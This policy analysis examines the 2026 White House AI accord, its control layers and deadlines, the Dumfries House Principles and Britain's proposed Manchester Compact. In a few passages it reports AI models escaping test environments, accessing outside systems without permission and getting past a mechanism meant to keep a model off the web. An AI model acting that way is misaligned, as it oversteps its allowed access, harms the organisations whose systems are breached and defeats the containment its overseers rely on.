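Reports give the White House text two names. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) and *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump published it on Truth Social as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the title most other reports use. Both names refer to the same document, since the companies and main commitments match. The White House referred to "the Accord" when it set deadlines in December, so that is the safer short name.

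Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the title is Trump's preferred term for AI and doesn't refer specifically to machines far more intelligent than people. On the day of the signing, he ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House commitment is two pages long, including a page for signatures. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not. The pact is national, with no other government as a party. But all six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, so readers can compare what the same developers promised in 2024 and in 2026.

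### Four layers of control

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of controls and audits. The table's middle column follows Mascellino's account, the fullest published summary.

| Layer | What it involves | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways | Tests for dangerous abilities, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie mainly to release |
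| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Anthropic's roughly annual review of its procedures; outside tests "when available and feasible" at OpenAI |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams, receive their reports and the auditors' reports, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Approval by Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust for some decisions to proceed |

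The arrangement resembles financial control in a listed company, where managers run the controls, outside auditors examine the accounts, and an audit committee of independent directors receives the auditors' findings. But financial auditors follow standards their client did not write, and investors can read the auditors' opinion. The reported terms of the accord include neither protection.

The provision on hacking is more direct than anything in the Seoul or G7 texts. It came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also reported testing incidents. Because the provision covers training as well as deployment, it applies to models that the public has never used. Read literally, "ensure" means that a company falls short every time one of its models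 gets into a system it should not, however good the company's procedures were.

The outside check is firmer than in most company policies, since the reported wording has no escape clause like OpenAI's. Its weakness is that a company can choose an "auditor or evaluator". An evaluator would normally test the model, but an auditor might only examine records and interview staff, so a company could fill the third layer without an outsider ever testing its model. Trump seemed doubtful about outside inspection, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex.

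The board committee could matter most when executives and safety staff disagree. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an internal team reports to independent directors, so such a warning could reach them without going through executives. But OpenAI's board had already set up a safety and security committee in 2024, so having a committee may not be enough. Much depends on what staff are free to tell the committee and whether it can overrule management.

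*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices in the accord, and that existing safeguards do not always work. For example, the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

### Repairs instead of a halt

Neither Mascellino's summary nor the passages that other reports quote contain a capability threshold, halt condition or testing schedule. The accord does not repeat or cancel the promise to halt that the same companies made in Seoul.

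When a control fails, the company has to fix it. Suppose a company's monitoring shows that a new model gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon, and the internal team confirms that the monitoring is accurate. The outside auditor then finds that the filters meant to block such requests are easy to bypass, and tells the board committee, which must make sure the company improves them. All four layers have worked as intended, but the reported terms do not require the company to keep the model off the market while it repairs the filters, or set a deadline for the repair.

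The first section's invented clause fares as follows.

| Part of the invented clause | What remains under the accord |
|---|---|
| Substantial help to a novice with a biological weapon | Biological risk is on the list to monitor, but no level of help triggers anything |
| No deployment until outside testers confirm the safeguards | Outsiders assess the controls, but release does not depend on their findings |
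| Test before deployment and at each fourfold rise in compute | Monitoring during training and deployment, without an interval |
| Stop training if the weights are not secure | The reported terms cover models breaking out into other systems, not thieves breaking in |

A company could turn what is left into this policy, which is also invented: "We should monitor our models for biological and other risks during training and deployment. An internal team and an outside auditor should check that our controls work, and a board committee should see that we fix any problems." The external check is the best preserved part, but the auditor no longer has any power over the release.

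This is almost the reverse of Seoul, where governments obtained a promise to halt but allowed companies to say that outsiders had no role. A signatory to both texts has promised to stop in an extreme case and to bring in an outsider, but not to have the outsider judge whether the extreme case has arrived.

### The deadlines of December and January

The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. About nine weeks later, on 3 December, they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House then published five dated commitments (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The list of companies included SpaceX in place of xAI, which the September reports had named.

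| Deadline | Commitment | What would meet it, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Appointing the staff |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Signing a contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Publishing a plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Adopting standards that the company wrote itself |
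| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Trying to hold one meeting |

Stan points out that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The board review is the least firmly worded of the five. In the White House wording, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reproduces from Reuters, the companies "will aim to" hold the review, whereas they "committed to" having the minimum standards in place.

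The order of the dates also creates a difficulty. A company must hire its auditor up to a month before it must have standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The auditor could begin by examining the draft standards, but if it helped write them, it would later be checking its own work. Certifiers under ISO/IEC 42001 may not advise clients on AI for this reason. The board committee's target date is the same day as the standards deadline, so at its first meeting the committee could confirm that the standards exist but would have little evidence about whether they work.

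The auditors will also need criteria to audit against. The INCITS standard is not ready, and the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning has not started work. ISO/IEC 42001 is available, but an auditor using it would mostly check whether each company follows its own rules. Deutscher mentions another candidate, a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from AI companies and business executives. If each signatory chooses its own criteria, passing an audit could mean something different for each of the six companies. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, but none of the five deadlines is for agreeing on them.

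Even so, the dates are an improvement on the September text. Outsiders will be able to ask each company in January to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. The government also revisited the text within weeks.

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

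Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December commitments support this objection, since the minimum standards are "internal" and the six companies don't have to adopt the same ones. A company could meet the deadline with a weak standard, probably more easily than with a strict one.

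A related criticism, from Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, is that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Auditors report to the company's own board, so a damaging finding could stay inside the company. Under the EU code, by contrast, such reports go to the AI Office.

Duball also noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so it would be the natural agency to pursue a company that advertised compliance with the accord and then ignored it.

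Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, wants "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the competitive pressures on developers. Courts may have to settle part of the liability question before Congress does. The plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face breach accuse OpenAI of violating a California law on computer access and fraud, and their lawyers argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. A finding against OpenAI could give developers a stronger financial reason to contain their models than the accord does, although a court would act only after the damage was done.

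Defenders see the accord as a workable first step. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, because safety is how companies earn trust.

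Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei both described the accord as a start, but they probably disagree about what should follow. Amodei wants a binding law, whereas Zuckerberg reportedly opposed even a federally backed standards body. Both positions are compatible with the accord because it refers only vaguely to the possibility of later "laws or regulations".

The case for the accord is strongest for companies whose own policies require little. xAI dropped the capability thresholds in its draft framework before publishing the final version, so an outside auditor and an independent board committee could add substantially to its policy. Anthropic already schedules outside reviews of its procedures and would have less to change. For all six companies, the accord sets out who should oversee the controls but leaves open how dangerous a model may be before the company has to hold it back.

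### A meeting at Dumfries House

King Charles convened the other group on 17 September 2026, twelve days before the White House signing. Dumfries House, in Ayrshire, is the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. The charity's statement, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), describes those present as representatives of civil society, the technology sector and government. They discussed whether they could agree on principles to champion together.

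The Ditchley Foundation then ran confidential discussions for eleven weeks. It had done similar work before the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, when it helped bring Chinese participants and leading AI researchers together. The King marked the publication of the principles with a reception at Buckingham Palace.

Private drafting lets company staff discuss limits on their own products without seeing each remark in the press, but it also hides the bargaining. Outsiders cannot compare successive drafts of the Dumfries House Principles, as they can with the EU code, so they cannot know whether someone proposed a halt condition that was later removed.

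The companies took part, but there is no sign that they signed. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants, but neither it nor D'Cruz mentions signatures. OpenAI also publicly endorsed the principles when George Osborne, who runs its programme for working with governments, said "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles", but this does not bind the company to do anything. For the other five, Ditchley's announcement records only that they contributed.

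### Prudence without a trigger

In the Ditchley Foundation's summary, the principles recognise AI as "an essential engine of human progress". They also cover service to people and the environment, "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, opportunities in work and education, and fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. Ditchley says the principles are meant to supply "human values and limits against which we might judge our choices", not to prescribe a regulatory system.

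This makes them a set of principles, and their differences from a company safety framework are clearest where both cover the same subject.

| Subject | Ditchley's summary | Company policies |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | "Prudence at the frontier" | OpenAI must "halt further development" at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Accountability | "Human accountability" | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed |
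| Transparency | Building trust by "making clear both its potential and the responsibilities that come with it" | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months |

"Prudence" could justify very different decisions. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run was prudent by most standards. A competitor that trained a similar model on schedule and added stronger filters before release could also call that prudent. An observer would need a capability threshold to say which company had fallen short.

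Accountability has the same problem in a milder form. Requiring a person to answer for what an AI system does is valuable, particularly when companies are handing more of their work to AI agents. But the three leading developers already leave final decisions to people inside the company. It is harder to settle whether those people must answer to anyone outside it.

The quoted aim on transparency concerns AI in general, so a developer could meet it by explaining the technology's promise and its own sense of responsibility, without publishing any test results.

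Osborne's statement for OpenAI is more demanding than the summary. He said that those building AI must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". Taken literally, that would rule out relaxing safeguards because a rival had released a dangerous model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this under certain conditions, and OpenAI has not said that it will change the framework.

A version of the invented clause based on the summary could read, "We should be prudent with our most advanced models, and people should remain accountable for what they do." This omits the biological weapon, the novice, the tests, the outside testers and the protection of the weights, so a developer could adopt it without changing any decision about a model.

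Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said that to make them work, engineers would have to settle who is accountable at each stage, from design to decommissioning. They would also have to test, verify and monitor systems as these change, and be equipped to intervene when something goes wrong. His list restores the testing and the idea of intervention from the invented clause, but someone would still have to decide when a test is due and which results call for intervention.

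Ditchley disclaims any regulatory purpose for the principles, so it would be unfair to judge them as a failed safety framework. They also treat AI companies as answerable for matters that company frameworks leave out. An AI model could pass every test for biological and cyber risks while its data centres strained local water supplies and most of its profits went to a few investors. The risk is that companies will cite their part in drafting the principles as evidence that their models are safe, which would be a misuse because the principles contain no test of safety.

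### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The British government wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to secure another international text, the "Manchester Compact". On 30 November 2026, four days before the Dumfries House Principles came out, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

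The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Disclosure and independent checks are closer to the operational provisions of a company framework than anything in Ditchley's summary. The outline does not mention capability thresholds, halt conditions or testing intervals, but governments have yet to negotiate the text.

Using the G20 will make it harder to agree on details. Its members include China and the United States, each of which has stayed out of an earlier summit text on AI. The G20 works by consensus, so a single government could insist on softer wording. But an agreement that included both countries would reach nearly all of the leading developers, which neither the White House accord nor the EU code does on a voluntary basis.

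The wording matters more for Britain than it would if an AI law were close. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before an AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. British negotiators could start from the detailed guide for developers that their government published in 2023. The draft compact would then show how much of that guide Britain still supports.
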